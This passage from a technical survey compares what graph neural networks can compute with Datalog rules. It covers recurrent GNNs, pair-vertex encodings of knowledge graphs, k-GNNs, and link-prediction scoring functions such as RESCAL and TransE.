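Author(x, y₁) ∧ Author(x, y₂) ∧ Likes(y₁) → Recommend(y₂)

On the dataset Author(dostoevsky, crime), Author(dostoevsky, idiot), Likes(crime), the rule derives Recommend(idiot). Without Likes(crime), it recommends nothing. The layer formula cannot reproduce this difference under the canonical encoding, because the vertex for idiot has no outgoing edges and so gets the same vector in both cases.

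Pflueger and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the encoding. Each binary predicate gets a second edge colour, and each binary fact produces an edge in both directions, one of each colour. If we write Author⁻ for the reversed predicate, the rule becomes

Author⁻(y₂, x) ∧ Author(x, y₁) ∧ Likes(y₁) → Recommend(y₂)

The body is now a tree with y₂ at its root, and two layers are enough. The first layer assigns a 1 to every author of a book the user likes, and the second passes this 1 to all the author's books. The earlier theorems still apply if we treat each reversed predicate as an additional binary predicate. Every layer then needs a second matrix B for each predicate.

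The network, like the rule, also derives Recommend(crime). Adding y₁ ≠ y₂ to the rule would prevent this, but no monotonic network computes the resulting rule, even with reversed edges. The two books have the same neighbours and differ only in the fact Likes(crime), so in every layer of a monotonic network the numbers at crime are at least as large as those at idiot. Any monotonic network that derives Recommend(idiot) on this dataset therefore also derives Recommend(crime).

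Adding reversed edges does not help the network detect triangles either. Every vertex of the triangle and the hexagon then has one outgoing edge of each colour, so all nine vectors are still equal.

### Named constants and unconnected facts

A Datalog rule may mention a particular constant. For a reading group on *The Idiot*, we might write

Likes(x, idiot) → Invited(x)

A dataset that contains only Likes(bob, idiot) and one that contains only Likes(bob, emma) have graphs that differ only in the names of their vertices. The network does not use these names, so it derives Invited(bob) on both or on neither. Tena Cucala and colleagues consider it desirable to ignore names when the aim is to analyse the structure of the data. If two users interact with different items in exactly the same way, the same general rules should produce their recommendations.

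When a particular constant matters, we can add a unary predicate that holds only for that constant. The rule then becomes Likes(x, y) ∧ IsIdiot(y) → Invited(x), which a single layer can compute. Each predicate added this way takes up one position in the input vectors.

Rules can also combine facts that no path connects:

Novel(x) ∧ Strike(y) → Delayed(x)

Under this rule, a strike anywhere delays every novel. From the dataset Novel(idiot), Strike(printers), it derives Delayed(idiot). The graph has no edges, so the network computes the vector for idiot from that vertex alone, and removing Strike(printers) does not change the vector. Adding layers or reversed edges makes no difference.

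Some GNNs have a global readout, which gives every vertex an aggregate over the whole graph as well as one over its neighbours. This makes the strike rule computable. If the readout is a sum, the network can also count vertices and so distinguish the triangle from the hexagon. It still cannot distinguish two separate triangles from a hexagon, because both graphs have six vertices and every vertex in them has the same vector.

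### Distance and recursion

A network with a fixed number of layers cannot compute reachability, which here means whether some path leads from a constant to one with the label U. As in the earlier chain of followers, a network with L layers gives the first vertex of a chain of L + 1 edges the same vector whether or not the last vertex has the label U.

Datalog can compute this property with a copying rule for U and the rule

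E(x, y) ∧ U(y) → U(x)

if we keep applying them until nothing changes. As an example, take the dataset E(a, b), E(b, c), E(c, d), U(d), E(e, f), E(f, e), and carry the binary facts over from round to round.

| Round | Constants with U |
|---|---|
| 0 | d |
| 1 | c, d |
| 2 | b, c, d |
| 3 | a, b, c, d |
| 4 | a, b, c, d |

The constants e and f point only to each other and never get U. Every round except the last adds at least one constant, so a dataset with n constants needs at most n rounds.

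A one-layer network can compute each round. So if a monotonic network keeps its input facts and is run repeatedly on its own output until nothing changes, it computes the ordinary Datalog fixpoint of its program.

A recurrent GNN provides this repetition by applying the same layer as many times as the input graph requires. *Logical Characterizations of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Reals and Floats* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2024) gives a recurrent network for reachability in which each vertex's vector is a single number. The number starts at 1 for vertices with U and 0 for all others. Each round adds the vertex's own number to the sum of its neighbours' numbers, and the activation function replaces any result above 1 with 1. Without this cap, the numbers on a cycle of vertices with U would double every round.

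### When should a recurrent network stop?

For reachability, n rounds are enough on a graph with n vertices, but a vertex's vector does not normally contain n. A 0 at a vertex may turn into a 1 a thousand rounds later or stay 0 forever. Several kinds of recurrent GNN handle this problem differently.

| Model | How the answer is determined | Numbers and functions |
|---|---|---|
| Pflueger and colleagues, recurrent | The yes-or-no answer at which a vertex settles, or "no" if it never settles | Real numbers, arbitrary functions |
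| Pflueger and colleagues, graph-size | The answer after a number of rounds that depends on the number of vertices | Real numbers, arbitrary functions |
| Ahvonen and colleagues | "Yes" if the vertex's vector ever belongs to a fixed accepting set | Either real numbers with arbitrary functions, or floating-point numbers, for which sums and capped ReLU suffice |
| Bollen and colleagues | The answer in the first round in which every vertex has a halting bit of 1 | Real numbers, sums, ReLU |
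| Bonet | The limit to which each vertex's vector converges | Real numbers, maximum or minimum, ReLU with or without a cap |

Most theorems about these models compare them with modal logics rather than Datalog. A modal formula describes the set of vertices where it holds. The formula ◇φ holds at a vertex if φ holds at some neighbour, and □φ holds if φ holds at all neighbours. Graded modal logics can also count neighbours, for example by requiring φ to hold at three or more.

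The modal μ-calculus adds two kinds of recursion. For the least fixpoint, μX.φ, we start with the empty set and apply φ until nothing changes. For the greatest fixpoint, νX.φ, we start with all vertices instead. Reachability is μX.(U ∨ ◇X), which corresponds to the recursive Datalog rule above. The opposite property, that no path leads to U, is νX.(¬U ∧ □X), but the Datalog rules used here allow neither ¬ nor □.

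#### Waiting for the answer to settle

Pflueger and colleagues prove that their recurrent networks can compute exactly the properties that never separate two vertices with the same final colour under colour refinement. Recursion thus removes the depth limit but does not solve the triangle problem. The graph-size networks can distinguish a triangle from a hexagon, but not two triangles from a hexagon.

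Recurrent networks can still detect that cycles exist. In one of the paper's examples, a network finds all vertices that lie on a cycle or on a path from one cycle to another. It starts with every vertex marked and repeatedly unmarks any vertex that has no incoming edge from a marked vertex or no outgoing edge to one. The vertices that remain marked are the answer. However, the network cannot determine how long the cycles are.

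The paper also shows that, among the properties that a certain local fixpoint logic can express, the recurrent networks compute exactly those definable in graded modal logic with least fixpoints and reversed edges. A practical drawback is that we have no general way to check whether an answer has settled, since it may stay the same for a thousand rounds and then change.

#### Accepting a vertex once

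Under the condition of Ahvonen and colleagues, acceptance is final, but a vertex not yet accepted may still be accepted in a later round. A network therefore cannot compute the property that no path leads to a vertex with U. Consider a vertex without U whose only edge leads back to itself. The network would have to accept it in some round t. But in a chain of t + 1 edges with U only at the last vertex, the first vertex has the same vector in round t, so the network would wrongly accept it too.

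With floating-point numbers, these networks have the same expressive power as the graded modal substitution calculus, a logic that applies modal rules repeatedly. Its program for reachability has two lines, X(0) := U and X := ◇X. The networks can count identical neighbours only up to some bound, because after enough additions of the same number, rounding leaves the sum unchanged. The paper defines the sum to run from the smallest number to the largest, so the order of the neighbours doesn't affect it.

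With real numbers and arbitrary functions, the networks can express the same properties as infinite disjunctions of graded modal formulas, including undecidable ones. But Ahvonen and colleagues prove that networks with real numbers and networks with floating-point numbers express the same properties among those definable in monadic second-order logic, which extends first-order logic with quantification over sets of vertices.

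#### Halting when every vertex is ready

Bollen and colleagues prove that halting networks can express every formula of the graded μ-calculus without receiving the number of vertices as input. Their networks compute each fixpoint with k iterations, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and check whether the last iteration changed anything.

On the chain from a to d in the table above, the second iteration adds only c. Vertex a has not changed yet, so its halting bit could already be 1 although its answer is still wrong. The network must therefore continue until no vertex changes. For formulas with nested fixpoints, it must also check the inner fixpoints at every step of the outer ones. The process always ends with the correct answer after a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the graph.

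ReLU networks compute continuous functions, so they cannot reset an arbitrarily large counter to 0 in one step when a bit changes from 0 to 1. The proof works around this by having the network lower the counter by 1 in each round and pause the rest of the computation until the counter reaches 0.

The paper leaves open whether halting networks can express any property definable in monadic second-order logic but not in the graded μ-calculus. They cannot if a classical theorem about monadic second-order logic still holds when restricted to finite graphs. Colcombet, Doumane and Kuperberg announced a proof of the finite version in 2024.

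#### The limit of message passing

*Repetition Makes Perfect* (Rosenbluth and Grohe, 2025) shows that if the input does include the number of vertices, recurrent GNNs with finite-precision parameters, sums and ReLU can compute every graph algorithm whose results respect colour refinement. The version published in 2026 adds that the construction increases time and memory only polynomially. Non-recurrent GNNs reach the same limit only if we may choose a different network for each graph size. On connected graphs, random initial values remove the restriction to colour refinement, because they can give otherwise identical vertices different vectors.

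#### Conditions we can check from the weights

Bonet studies recurrent networks that aggregate by maximum or minimum and gives sufficient conditions for convergence that we can check from the weights. Bonet also proves that a class of converging networks with finitely many possible limit vectors computes exactly the Boolean combinations of reachability and safety properties. A safety property holds when every vertex along every path satisfies some condition.

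Networks in this class cannot express that some path from x continues forever (νX.◇X). This restriction depends on the conditions that define the class. Suppose a network starts every vertex at 1 and each round replaces its number with the maximum over its neighbours, or with 0 if it has none. On every finite graph, a vertex settles at 1 exactly when some path from it continues forever. This network falls outside Bonet's class, which also requires that the same limits can be computed by starting every vertex at the value of an isolated vertex. That value is 0 here, and from all zeros the network never produces a 1.

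Properties that nest the two kinds of fixpoint are harder, because the outer computation needs a signal that the inner one has finished. One such property is that x can reach a vertex from which some path stays in U forever. According to Bonet, the halting bits of Bollen and colleagues provide this signal from outside the network, whereas Bollen and Vansummeren, in *On Halting vs Converging in Recurrent Graph Neural Networks*, produce it inside the network with counters that grow with the graph.

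## Can a network derive new binary facts if pairs get their own vertices?

Under the canonical encoding, a network computes vectors only for single constants, so reversed edges, global readouts and recurrence can change which unary facts it derives but cannot add binary facts. *A Theory of Link Prediction via Relational Weisfeiler-Leman on Knowledge Graphs* (2023) gives the same reason for why standard GNNs for relational data are better suited to classifying vertices than to predicting links. One remedy is to give pairs of constants their own vertices. A binary fact then becomes an entry in a pair's vector, and a network can derive it in the same way as a unary fact.

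### An encoding with pair vertices

The encoding that Tena Cucala and colleagues introduced in 2022 creates a vertex for each constant. It also creates the vertices (a, b) and (b, a) for any two constants a and b that occur together in a binary fact. The vertices for constants record unary facts as before. The vectors now also have a position for each binary predicate, and the vertex (a, b) has a 1 in the position for R if the dataset contains R(a, b).

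Since the vectors now hold the binary predicates, the edges only need to record how vertices are related. Four colours are enough, however many predicates there are:

- c₁ connects (a, b) to its first constant, a.
- c₂ connects (a, b) to its second constant, b.
- c₃ connects (a, b) to (b, a).
- c₄ connects a to b.

The edges have no direction, so information flows both ways. The paper's example is the single-user dataset used earlier:

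Author(dostoevsky, crime), Author(dostoevsky, idiot), Likes(crime)

If the vector positions are ordered Likes, Recommend, Author, and we shorten the names to d, c and i, the complete encoding is:

| Vertex | Vector | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | (0, 0, 0) | (d, c), (d, i) | (c, d), (i, d) | – | c, i |
| c | (1, 0, 0) | (c, d) | (d, c) | – | d |
| i | (0, 0, 0) | (i, d) | (d, i) | – | d |
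| (d, c) | (0, 0, 1) | d | c | (c, d) | – |
| (c, d) | (0, 0, 0) | c | d | (d, c) | – |
| (d, i) | (0, 0, 1) | d | i | (i, d) | – |
| (i, d) | (0, 0, 0) | i | d | (d, i) | – |

The graph has seven vertices and twelve edges. It has no vertex for the pair of books, because no fact mentions both.

The decoder reads unary facts from the constants' vertices and binary facts from the pair vertices, and it ignores all other entries. Binary input facts are therefore no longer carried over to the output automatically. A network whose weights and biases are all 0 outputs neither Author fact, so the copying rule Author(x, y) → Author(x, y) is sound only for networks that preserve the Author entry of the pair vertices.

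INDIGO, an earlier system by Liu and colleagues (2021), uses a smaller graph. As Tena Cucala and colleagues describe it, INDIGO puts the constants in an arbitrary fixed order and creates one vertex for both orders of a pair. Each binary predicate has two positions, one for facts that follow the fixed order and one for facts that reverse it. Unary facts about a constant a are stored at the vertex (a, a), and edges of a single colour connect all vertices that share a constant. With alphabetical order, the example needs only five vertices and five edges.

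However, the order can affect the conclusions. The arguments of Author(dostoevsky, idiot) are in alphabetical order but those of Author(dostoevsky, crime) are not, so a network that preserves only the first of the two Author positions keeps only one of these facts. Rules that describe such a system need a built-in predicate x ⪯ y for the order.

The single colour also loses the order of the constants in a pair. Suppose a dataset contains Author(dostoevsky, idiot) and one other fact, either Likes(idiot) or Likes(dostoevsky). In both cases, the pair's vertex has one neighbour with Likes and one without, and the graph doesn't show which one is the book. The network therefore cannot compute the rule Author(x, y) ∧ Likes(y) → S(x, y). A single layer can compute it if the edges to the two constants have separate colours, c₁ and c₂.

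### The encoder and decoder as rules

To write the 2022 encoder as a Datalog program, we need names for the new vertices. Tena Cucala and colleagues use function terms, which are names built from other names: f(a) stands for the vertex of a, and g(a, b) for the vertex of the pair (a, b). Each unary predicate A has the rule A(x) → U_A(f(x)). Each binary predicate R has these rules:

| Purpose | Rules |
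|---|---|
| Label | R(x, y) → U_R(g(x, y)) |
| Colour c₁ | R(x, y) → E₁(f(x), g(x, y)) and R(x, y) → E₁(f(y), g(y, x)) |
| Colour c₂ | R(x, y) → E₂(f(y), g(x, y)) and R(x, y) → E₂(f(x), g(y, x)) |
| Colour c₃ | R(x, y) → E₃(g(x, y), g(y, x)) |
| Colour c₄ | R(x, y) → E₄(f(x), f(y)) |

Every edge rule also has a second version with the arguments of E swapped, because edges in the canonical encoding are directed. The decoder needs only the rules U_A(f(x)) → A(x) and U_R(g(x, y)) → R(x, y).

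If we apply the encoding rules to a dataset and treat the terms as ordinary constants, the canonical encoding of the result is exactly the graph with pair vertices. The whole system therefore computes

T_dec( T_N( T_enc(D) ) )

and if the network N is equivalent to a program P, we can replace T_N with T_P. All the theorems about the canonical encoding still apply to the middle step.

As an example, suppose that P contains the rule

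E₃(u, w) ∧ U_Author(w) → U_WrittenBy(u)

A single layer can compute this rule by passing the Author entry along c₃ edges. The encoder produces E₃ facts only for terms of the form g(x, y) and g(y, x), so u must be g(x, y) and w must be g(y, x). The atom U_Author(g(y, x)) comes from Author(y, x), and the decoder turns U_WrittenBy(g(x, y)) into WrittenBy(x, y). The three steps together compute

Author(y, x) → WrittenBy(x, y)

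The function terms have disappeared. Tena Cucala and colleagues note that the composition can always be rewritten without them, as an equivalent ordinary Datalog program. The network itself still derives only unary facts, but the encoder and decoder let us read some of them as binary facts.

### Only pairs that already share a fact

The encoding rules create the term g(a, b) only if the dataset contains R(a, b) or R(b, a) for some binary predicate R. The network adds no vertices, and the decoder can output S(a, b) only if g(a, b) exists. So the system can derive a binary fact about a and b only if the dataset already contains one, whatever the network's weights and aggregation function.

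We can see the limit by choosing biases so large that every entry of every vector reaches the threshold. On the dataset R(a, b), R(b, c), this network derives every binary predicate for (a, b), (b, a), (b, c) and (c, b), but still nothing for (a, c). The transitivity rule

R(x, y) ∧ R(y, z) → R(x, z)

derives R(a, c) from the same two facts, so no network can compute it under this encoding. For the same reason, the system cannot derive Recommend(bob, idiot) from the original books dataset. It can recommend only *Crime and Punishment*, which Bob already likes. Tena Cucala and colleagues also blame this limit for many of the links that their 2022 system missed in tests.

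For pairs that do share a fact, one layer with ReLU and threshold 1 can compute several useful kinds of rule:

| Rule | What the vertex (x, y) adds up |
|---|---|
| LedTeam(x, y) → PlayedFor(x, y) | its own LedTeam entry |
| Sibling(y, x) → Sibling(x, y) | the Sibling entry of its c₃ neighbour |
| HasCapital(y, x) → CapitalOf(x, y) | the HasCapital entry of its c₃ neighbour |
| Follows(x, y) ∧ Follows(y, x) → Friends(x, y) | its own Follows entry and that of its c₃ neighbour, minus 1 |
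| Likes(x, y) ∧ Novel(y) → LikesNovel(x, y) | its own Likes entry and the Novel entry of its c₂ neighbour, minus 1 |

The first three are simplified versions of rules that Tena Cucala and colleagues found in their trained networks. With more layers, the conditions on x and y can grow into trees. In general, the 2022 paper proves that every rule needed for a binary head has the form

Γ_x ∧ B ∧ Γ_y → S(x, y)

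Here B contains at least one binary atom that links x and y, in either direction. Γ_x and Γ_y share no variables and are tree-like bodies for x and y, except that their binary atoms may point either way. A rule of this form can require that x and y each like some novel, but not that they like the same one.

### Why a vertex for every pair is not enough

An encoder can also create a vertex g(a, b) for every pair of constants a and b, whether or not they share a fact. The vertex g(a, c) then exists, so a network can derive R(a, c). Tena Cucala and colleagues point out that this encoder lets the system compute more functions even if the network stays the same.

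However, if the edges still follow the four-colour scheme, the network cannot compute transitivity. To show this, we take two separate copies of the path:

R(a, b), R(b, c), R(a′, b′), R(b′, c′)

Transitivity derives R(a, c) and R(a′, c′), but not R(a, c′). Swapping the two copies leaves the dataset unchanged, so a and a′ have equal vectors in every layer, and so do c and c′. We now compare (a, c) with (a, c′), and (c, a) with (c′, a). All four vertices start with the zero vector. If the vectors in each comparison are equal after some layer, they are also equal after the next:

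- Along c₁, (a, c) and (a, c′) both receive the vector of a.
- Along c₂, they receive the vectors of c and c′, which are equal.
- Along c₃, they receive the vectors of (c, a) and (c′, a), which are equal by assumption.

The same reasoning works for (c, a) and (c′, a), with c₁ and c₂ exchanged. Edges of colour c₄ connect only constants, and they do so in the same way for both copies. So (a, c) and (a, c′) have equal vectors in every layer, and any network that derives R(a, c) also derives the incorrect R(a, c′). The argument holds for every aggregation function and for negative weights.

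A network can compute a looser rule instead:

R(x, y) ∧ R(y, w) ∧ R(u, v) ∧ R(v, z) → R(x, z)

This rule requires a two-edge path starting at x and a two-edge path ending at z, but they need not be the same path. Four layers are enough to compute it. On a single copy of the path, the rule derives only R(a, c), just as transitivity does, so a test on that dataset would not distinguish the two rules. On two copies, it also derives R(a, c′) and R(a′, c), which transitivity does not.

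The same problem affects the original encoding, even where the shared-fact limit does not apply. If we add S(a, c), S(a, c′), S(a′, c) and S(a′, c′) to the two copies, all the vertices in the comparison exist under the original encoding, and they still have equal vectors. The network therefore cannot compute the rule R(x, y) ∧ R(y, z) ∧ S(x, z) → R(x, z) either. The rule's body is a triangle, and the network cannot check that the path from x and the path to z go through the same y.

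### Edges that make transitivity possible

The network can compute transitivity if we change the edges between pairs. For every fact R(x, y) and every constant z, we draw an edge from (x, z) to (y, z), and we draw no other edges of this colour. The encoding rule is

R(x, y) → E_R(g(x, z), g(y, z))

The variable z does not occur in the body, so it ranges over all constants in the dataset. Pairs such as (a, a) also need vertices, since transitivity derives R(a, a) from R(a, b) and R(b, a).

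One layer now suffices. Each pair vertex adds its own R entry to the largest R entry among its E_R neighbours, and the threshold is 1. On the two copies of the path, this gives:

| Vertex | Own entry | E_R neighbour and its entry | R in the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 1 | (b, b): 0 | yes |
| (b, c) | 1 | (c, c): 0 | yes |
| (a, c) | 0 | (b, c): 1 | yes |
| (a, c′) | 0 | (b, c′): 0 | no |

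The network's program has the rule E_R(u, w) ∧ U_R(w) → U_R(u) and a copying rule for U_R. If we replace u with g(x, z) and w with g(y, z), the first rule becomes R(x, y) ∧ R(y, z) → R(x, z). The first rule also computed one round of reachability earlier. For a fixed z, the vertices (x, z) form a copy of the original graph in which U_R marks every constant with an edge to z, and the network then marks every constant with a marked neighbour.

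The encoder makes sure that both ends of an edge refer to the same z and that R(x, y) holds, and the network checks whether R(y, z) holds. With the four-colour scheme, the encoder does not connect (x, z) directly to (y, z), and the network cannot make up for the missing edge.

As before, L such layers derive R(x, z) only for paths of up to L + 1 edges. On the chain R(a, b), R(b, c), R(c, d), one layer derives R(a, c) and R(b, d) but not R(a, d). If we encode the output again and run the network a second time, the new facts produce new edges, and the network derives R(a, d). With one layer, each further run doubles the maximum path length.

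The price is a much larger graph. For n constants and m binary facts, each about a different pair of distinct constants, the sizes are:

| Encoding | Vertices | Edges | Size for n = 10,000 and m = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | n | m | 10,000 vertices, 50,000 edges |
| Pairs that share a fact, four colours | n + 2m | 6m | 110,000 vertices, 300,000 edges |
| All pairs, E_R edges | n² | nm | 100 million vertices, 500 million edges |

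The second row assumes that no two facts contain the same two constants in opposite orders. In the third row, the edges never change the second constant of a pair, so the graph consists of n separate copies of the original. One copy, with n vertices and m edges, is enough to find all facts R(x, z) for a particular z. This is related to the idea of networks that mark a source constant.

### The same choice in k-GNNs

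The k-GNNs in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* (Morris, Ritzert and colleagues, 2018) also depend on which pairs the encoder connects. The initial vector for a set of k vertices records the structure of the subgraph on those vertices, which for k = 2 shows whether the two are adjacent. Two sets are neighbours if they differ in exactly one element, and local neighbours if the original graph also has an edge between the two elements that differ. So {x, z} and {y, z} are local neighbours exactly when x and y are adjacent, which is the condition for an E_R edge without its direction.

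We can see the difference on two graphs that ordinary GNNs cannot tell apart, a pair of triangles and a hexagon. Take two adjacent vertices in either graph and look at the neighbours of their set:

| Neighbours | In two triangles | In a hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 adjacent pairs, 6 non-adjacent pairs | 2 adjacent pairs, 6 non-adjacent pairs |
| Local only | 2 adjacent pairs | 2 non-adjacent pairs |

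With local neighbours, one layer distinguishes the graphs. If the network sums over all neighbours with the same weights, it cannot distinguish them at any depth, because every non-adjacent pair also has four adjacent and four non-adjacent pairs as neighbours in both graphs. Morris and colleagues mention using separate weights for local and other neighbours, and also propose a version with local neighbours only. *Weisfeiler and Leman go sparse* (Morris, Rattan and Mutzel, 2019) develops local variants for ordered tuples, which use fewer neighbours and run much faster. One of them distinguishes strictly more graphs than the original test.

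Tena Cucala and colleagues use ordered pairs when they write the local version for k = 2 as rules. For each z other than x and y, a fact R(x, y) produces two edges of the same colour, one from (x, z) to (y, z) and one from (z, x) to (z, y). The shared colour causes no problem for the one-layer transitivity network if the graph is undirected. But if R has a direction, the same network would also derive R(x, z) from R(x, w) and R(z, w). Giving the two kinds of edge separate colours avoids this.

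Their encoder also needs negation, because it gives a pair one label if R(x, y) is in the dataset and another if it is not. Adding R(x, y) removes the second label, so the whole system can lose a conclusion even if the network is monotonic. A program for the whole system shows that the encoder causes this loss.

Experiments by Morris and colleagues suggest that the additional vertices can help in practice. They tested k-GNNs that combined single vertices with pairs, triples or both on twelve properties of 133,385 small molecules. The best k-GNN for each property reduced the mean absolute error by an average of 54.45% compared with an ordinary GNN. Adding layers to the ordinary GNN to match the k-GNNs' parameter count did not improve its results. Molecules are small enough for this approach, but a knowledge graph with 10,000 constants has about 50 million sets of two constants and 167 billion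 sets of three.

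## What do scoring functions and marking the source add?

A vertex for every pair of constants makes the graph very large, so many link prediction systems use one vertex per constant. Some run the network once and use a scoring function to compare the final vectors of two constants. Others mark one constant, the source, before running the network, then use the output at each other vertex to predict whether the source links to it.

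### Scoring two vectors

A scoring function f takes a binary predicate R and two vectors, h and t, and returns a number. The system runs a GNN on the canonical encoding and derives R(a, b) if f(R, h, t) reaches a threshold θ, where h and t are the final vectors of a and b. It tests every binary predicate on every ordered pair of constants, including pairs that share no fact. The decoder does not use the edges, so the output includes an input fact only if that fact's score reaches θ.

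The function RESCAL, for example, multiplies the two vectors by a matrix M_R. Suppose the network passes its input vectors through unchanged, and the matrix for Recommend has a 1 in the row for User and the column for Novel and zeros elsewhere. The score is then the User entry of h times the Novel entry of t. With θ = 1, the system computes

User(x) ∧ Novel(y) → Recommend(x, y)

On the books dataset, this rule derives Recommend(bob, idiot), which was out of reach for the 2022 pair encoding.

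Matthew Morris and colleagues (not the Christopher Morris of the k-GNNs) examine the following scoring functions, where r is a learned vector for the predicate R.

| Function | Score |
|---|---|
| RESCAL | hᵀ M_R t |
| DistMult | hᵀ M_R t with a diagonal M_R, which equals Σᵢ hᵢ rᵢ tᵢ |
| ANALOGY | hᵀ M_R t, where M_R commutes with its transpose and with the other predicates' matrices |
| TuckER | Σᵢⱼₖ W[i, j, k] hᵢ rⱼ tₖ, with one W for all predicates |
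| SimplE | ½ (Σᵢ hᵢ rᵢ tᵢ + Σᵢ hᵢ r′ᵢ tᵢ), with a second vector r′ for R |
| HolE | Σᵢ rᵢ Σⱼ hⱼ t₍ⱼ₊ᵢ₎, with positions counted in a circle |
| TATEC | hᵀ M_R t + hᵀ r + tᵀ r + hᵀ D t |
| NTN | rᵀ σ(hᵀ T_R t + M¹_R h + M²_R t + b_R) |
| SLM | NTN with T_R and b_R set to 0 |
| MLP | wᵀ σ(M¹ h + M² r + M³ t) |
| SME | g₁(h, r)ᵀ g₂(t, r), with neural networks g₁ and g₂ |
| NAM | tᵀ N(h, r), with a deep neural network N |
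| ConvE | tᵀ C(h, r), where C arranges h and r in grids and applies a convolution |
| TransE | −‖h + r − t‖ |
| ComplEx | the real part of hᵀ M_R t̄, with complex numbers |

A scoring function is monotonically increasing if raising any entry of its two nonnegative input vectors never lowers the score. Every function in the table except TransE and ComplEx has this property if its parameters are nonnegative and its nonlinear functions are increasing and nonnegative, such as ReLU.

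TransE measures a distance, so h and t have opposite signs in its formula. If r = 0 and h = t = 1, raising t to 2 lowers the score from 0 to −1, and similar cases exist for every r. In real numbers, ComplEx combines four products, one of which has a minus sign. Removing that product leaves a severely limited version, which Morris and colleagues decided not to use.

### Equal vectors get equal scores

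Consider a dataset with two facts and no unary predicates:

R(a, b), R(c, d)

The vertices for b and d have equal vectors in every layer, and so do those for a and c. The scores of S(a, b) and S(a, d) are therefore equal, and the system derives both facts or neither. The copying rule R(x, y) → S(x, y) derives S(a, b) but not S(a, d), so no GNN with a scoring function is equivalent to it. This also holds if S is R itself, so the system cannot reproduce its binary input exactly. Adding reversed edges, allowing negative weights or changing the aggregation function doesn't help, because the vectors of b and d stay equal.

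A pair encoding computes the copying rule with a single layer, because (a, b) has its own vertex and (a, d) does not. The two methods complement each other because pair vertices can distinguish a linked pair from an unlinked one, while scoring functions can score pairs that share no fact.

We could separate b from d by giving every vertex a unique initial vector, but the network would then depend on the specific constants, and we could not apply it to new ones. For datasets without unary predicates, Morris and colleagues instead add a dummy predicate that holds for every constant.

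*Understanding Expressivity of GNN in Rule Learning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this limit for CompGCN, a common GNN for knowledge graphs. Any rule CompGCN can learn for R(x, y) combines conditions on x alone with conditions on y alone. This is enough for a relation such as "x and y have the same colour", but not for one that depends on a path from x to y. On six synthetic datasets built from rules that depend on such a path, CompGCN and the similar R-GCN predicted at most 6.7% of the test facts correctly.

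### Equivalent programs for scored networks

For monotonic networks, the limit takes the form of a Datalog theorem. Let N be a monotonic max GNN and f any monotonically increasing scoring function. Morris and colleagues prove that the combination is equivalent to a finite program whose rules have the form

Γ_x ∧ Γ_y → R(x, y)

Here Γ_x is tree-like for x, Γ_y is tree-like for y, and the two share no variables. The limits on depth and fan-out are the same as for unary heads, and the program contains every rule within these limits that is sound for the combination.

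The proof is the same as for unary heads, except that it traces the computation back from both constants, which gives two trees. The rule is sound because f is monotonically increasing. For a derived fact R(a, a), the rule still has two head variables, and both match a.

A composition rule R₁(x, z) ∧ R₂(z, y) → R₃(x, y) can be sound for such a system, but only if a sound rule with two separate trees subsumes it. With reversed edges, one candidate is

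R₁(x, z₁) ∧ R₂(z₂, y) → R₃(x, y)

which no longer requires z₁ and z₂ to be the same constant.

For RESCAL, we can also turn a program into an equivalent network. The construction for unary rules gives a hidden vector with one 0/1 position for each tree-like body. For every rule Γ_x ∧ Γ_y → R(x, y), we put a 1 in M_R at the row for Γ_x and the column for Γ_y. The score is then the number of matching rules, so the threshold θ = 1 gives exactly the program's conclusions.

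Networks that sum over neighbours are harder, because a score may grow with every new neighbour. Morris and colleagues cover them if the activation functions are unbounded and the scoring function is nonnegative bilinear, meaning it has the form hᵀ M_R t with no negative entries in M_R. They list RESCAL, DistMult, ANALOGY and TuckER as bilinear. HolE and SimplE, as written in the table, can be rewritten in the same bilinear form.

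The proof uses a number α such that raising a vector entry beyond α cannot change the output. This α is the least natural number with α · w · ε ≥ θ, where w is the smallest nonzero entry of M_R and ε is the smallest nonzero number that can occur in a final vector. The largest such α over all predicates then limits how many neighbours each layer needs to consider.

For example, suppose a network counts the novels n(x) that x has written, and the score for Peers(x, y) is ½ · n(x) · n(y) with θ = 2. Here w = ½ and ε = 1, so α = 4, and a fifth novel by either author never changes the output. The network outputs Peers(x, y) when n(x) · n(y) is at least 4, and three rules express this condition. The first requires at least four novels by x and one by y, the second at least two by each, and the third at least one by x and four by y. Inequalities in the rules ensure that the novels counted for each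 author are distinct.

### Patterns built into a scoring function

With some scoring functions, a system that derives one conclusion must also derive another, whatever network produces the vectors. DistMult gives the same score when we swap h and t, so a system that uses it derives P(b, a) whenever it derives P(a, b). Such a system cannot compute the rule for recommending novels to users, because if it recommended *The Idiot* to Bob, it would also recommend Bob to *The Idiot*.

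Researchers call such relations rule patterns. Morris and colleagues distinguish a stronger sense of having a pattern, in which every function in a family satisfies it for all vectors, from a weaker sense, in which at least one function does. DistMult has symmetry, M₁(x, y) → M₁(y, x), in the stronger sense. It has hierarchy, M₁(x, y) → M₂(x, y), in the weaker sense, since we can give both predicates the same r.

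TransE can satisfy composition in the weaker sense. With θ = 0, it derives R₁(a, b) only if h_a + r₁ = h_b, and R₂(b, c) only if h_b + r₂ = h_c. If r₃ = r₁ + r₂, it also derives R₃(a, c) whenever it derives both of these facts. This pattern relates derived facts to each other but does not let the system find a path in the input. If two constants c and c′ have equal vectors, TransE still gives R₃(a, c) and R₃(a, c′) the same score.

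Morris and colleagues use these patterns to derive new sound rules from known ones. Suppose the scoring function satisfies B₁ ∧ … ∧ Bₙ → H for all vectors, and that for each Bᵢ some rule Aᵢ → Bᵢ without inequalities is sound for the system. Then A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ → H is also sound. For example, under DistMult, if A → P(x, y) is sound, then A → P(y, x) is too and needs no separate test.

Other rules need a test. For monotonic max networks, one run on the facts in the rule body is enough, as with unary heads. With sums, two variables that stand for the same constant may contribute less than two separate constants would, so we need one dataset for each way of merging variables that the inequalities allow. For the rule

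P₁(x, y) ∧ U₁(x) → P₂(x, y)

the datasets are P₁(a, b), U₁(a) and P₁(a, a), U₁(a). The rule is sound exactly when the system derives P₂(a, b) from the first and P₂(a, a) from the second. A body with three variables and no inequalities needs 5 datasets, and one with five variables needs 52.

If a head variable is missing from the body, its constant must still occur in the test dataset, so the test adds a fact whose edge points from a fresh constant to that constant. Vertices receive vectors only along their outgoing edges, so the added fact does not affect the vector of the constant being tested. To find sound rules, we can list the candidates up to some size and test each one that no known sound rule subsumes.

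### Marking the source

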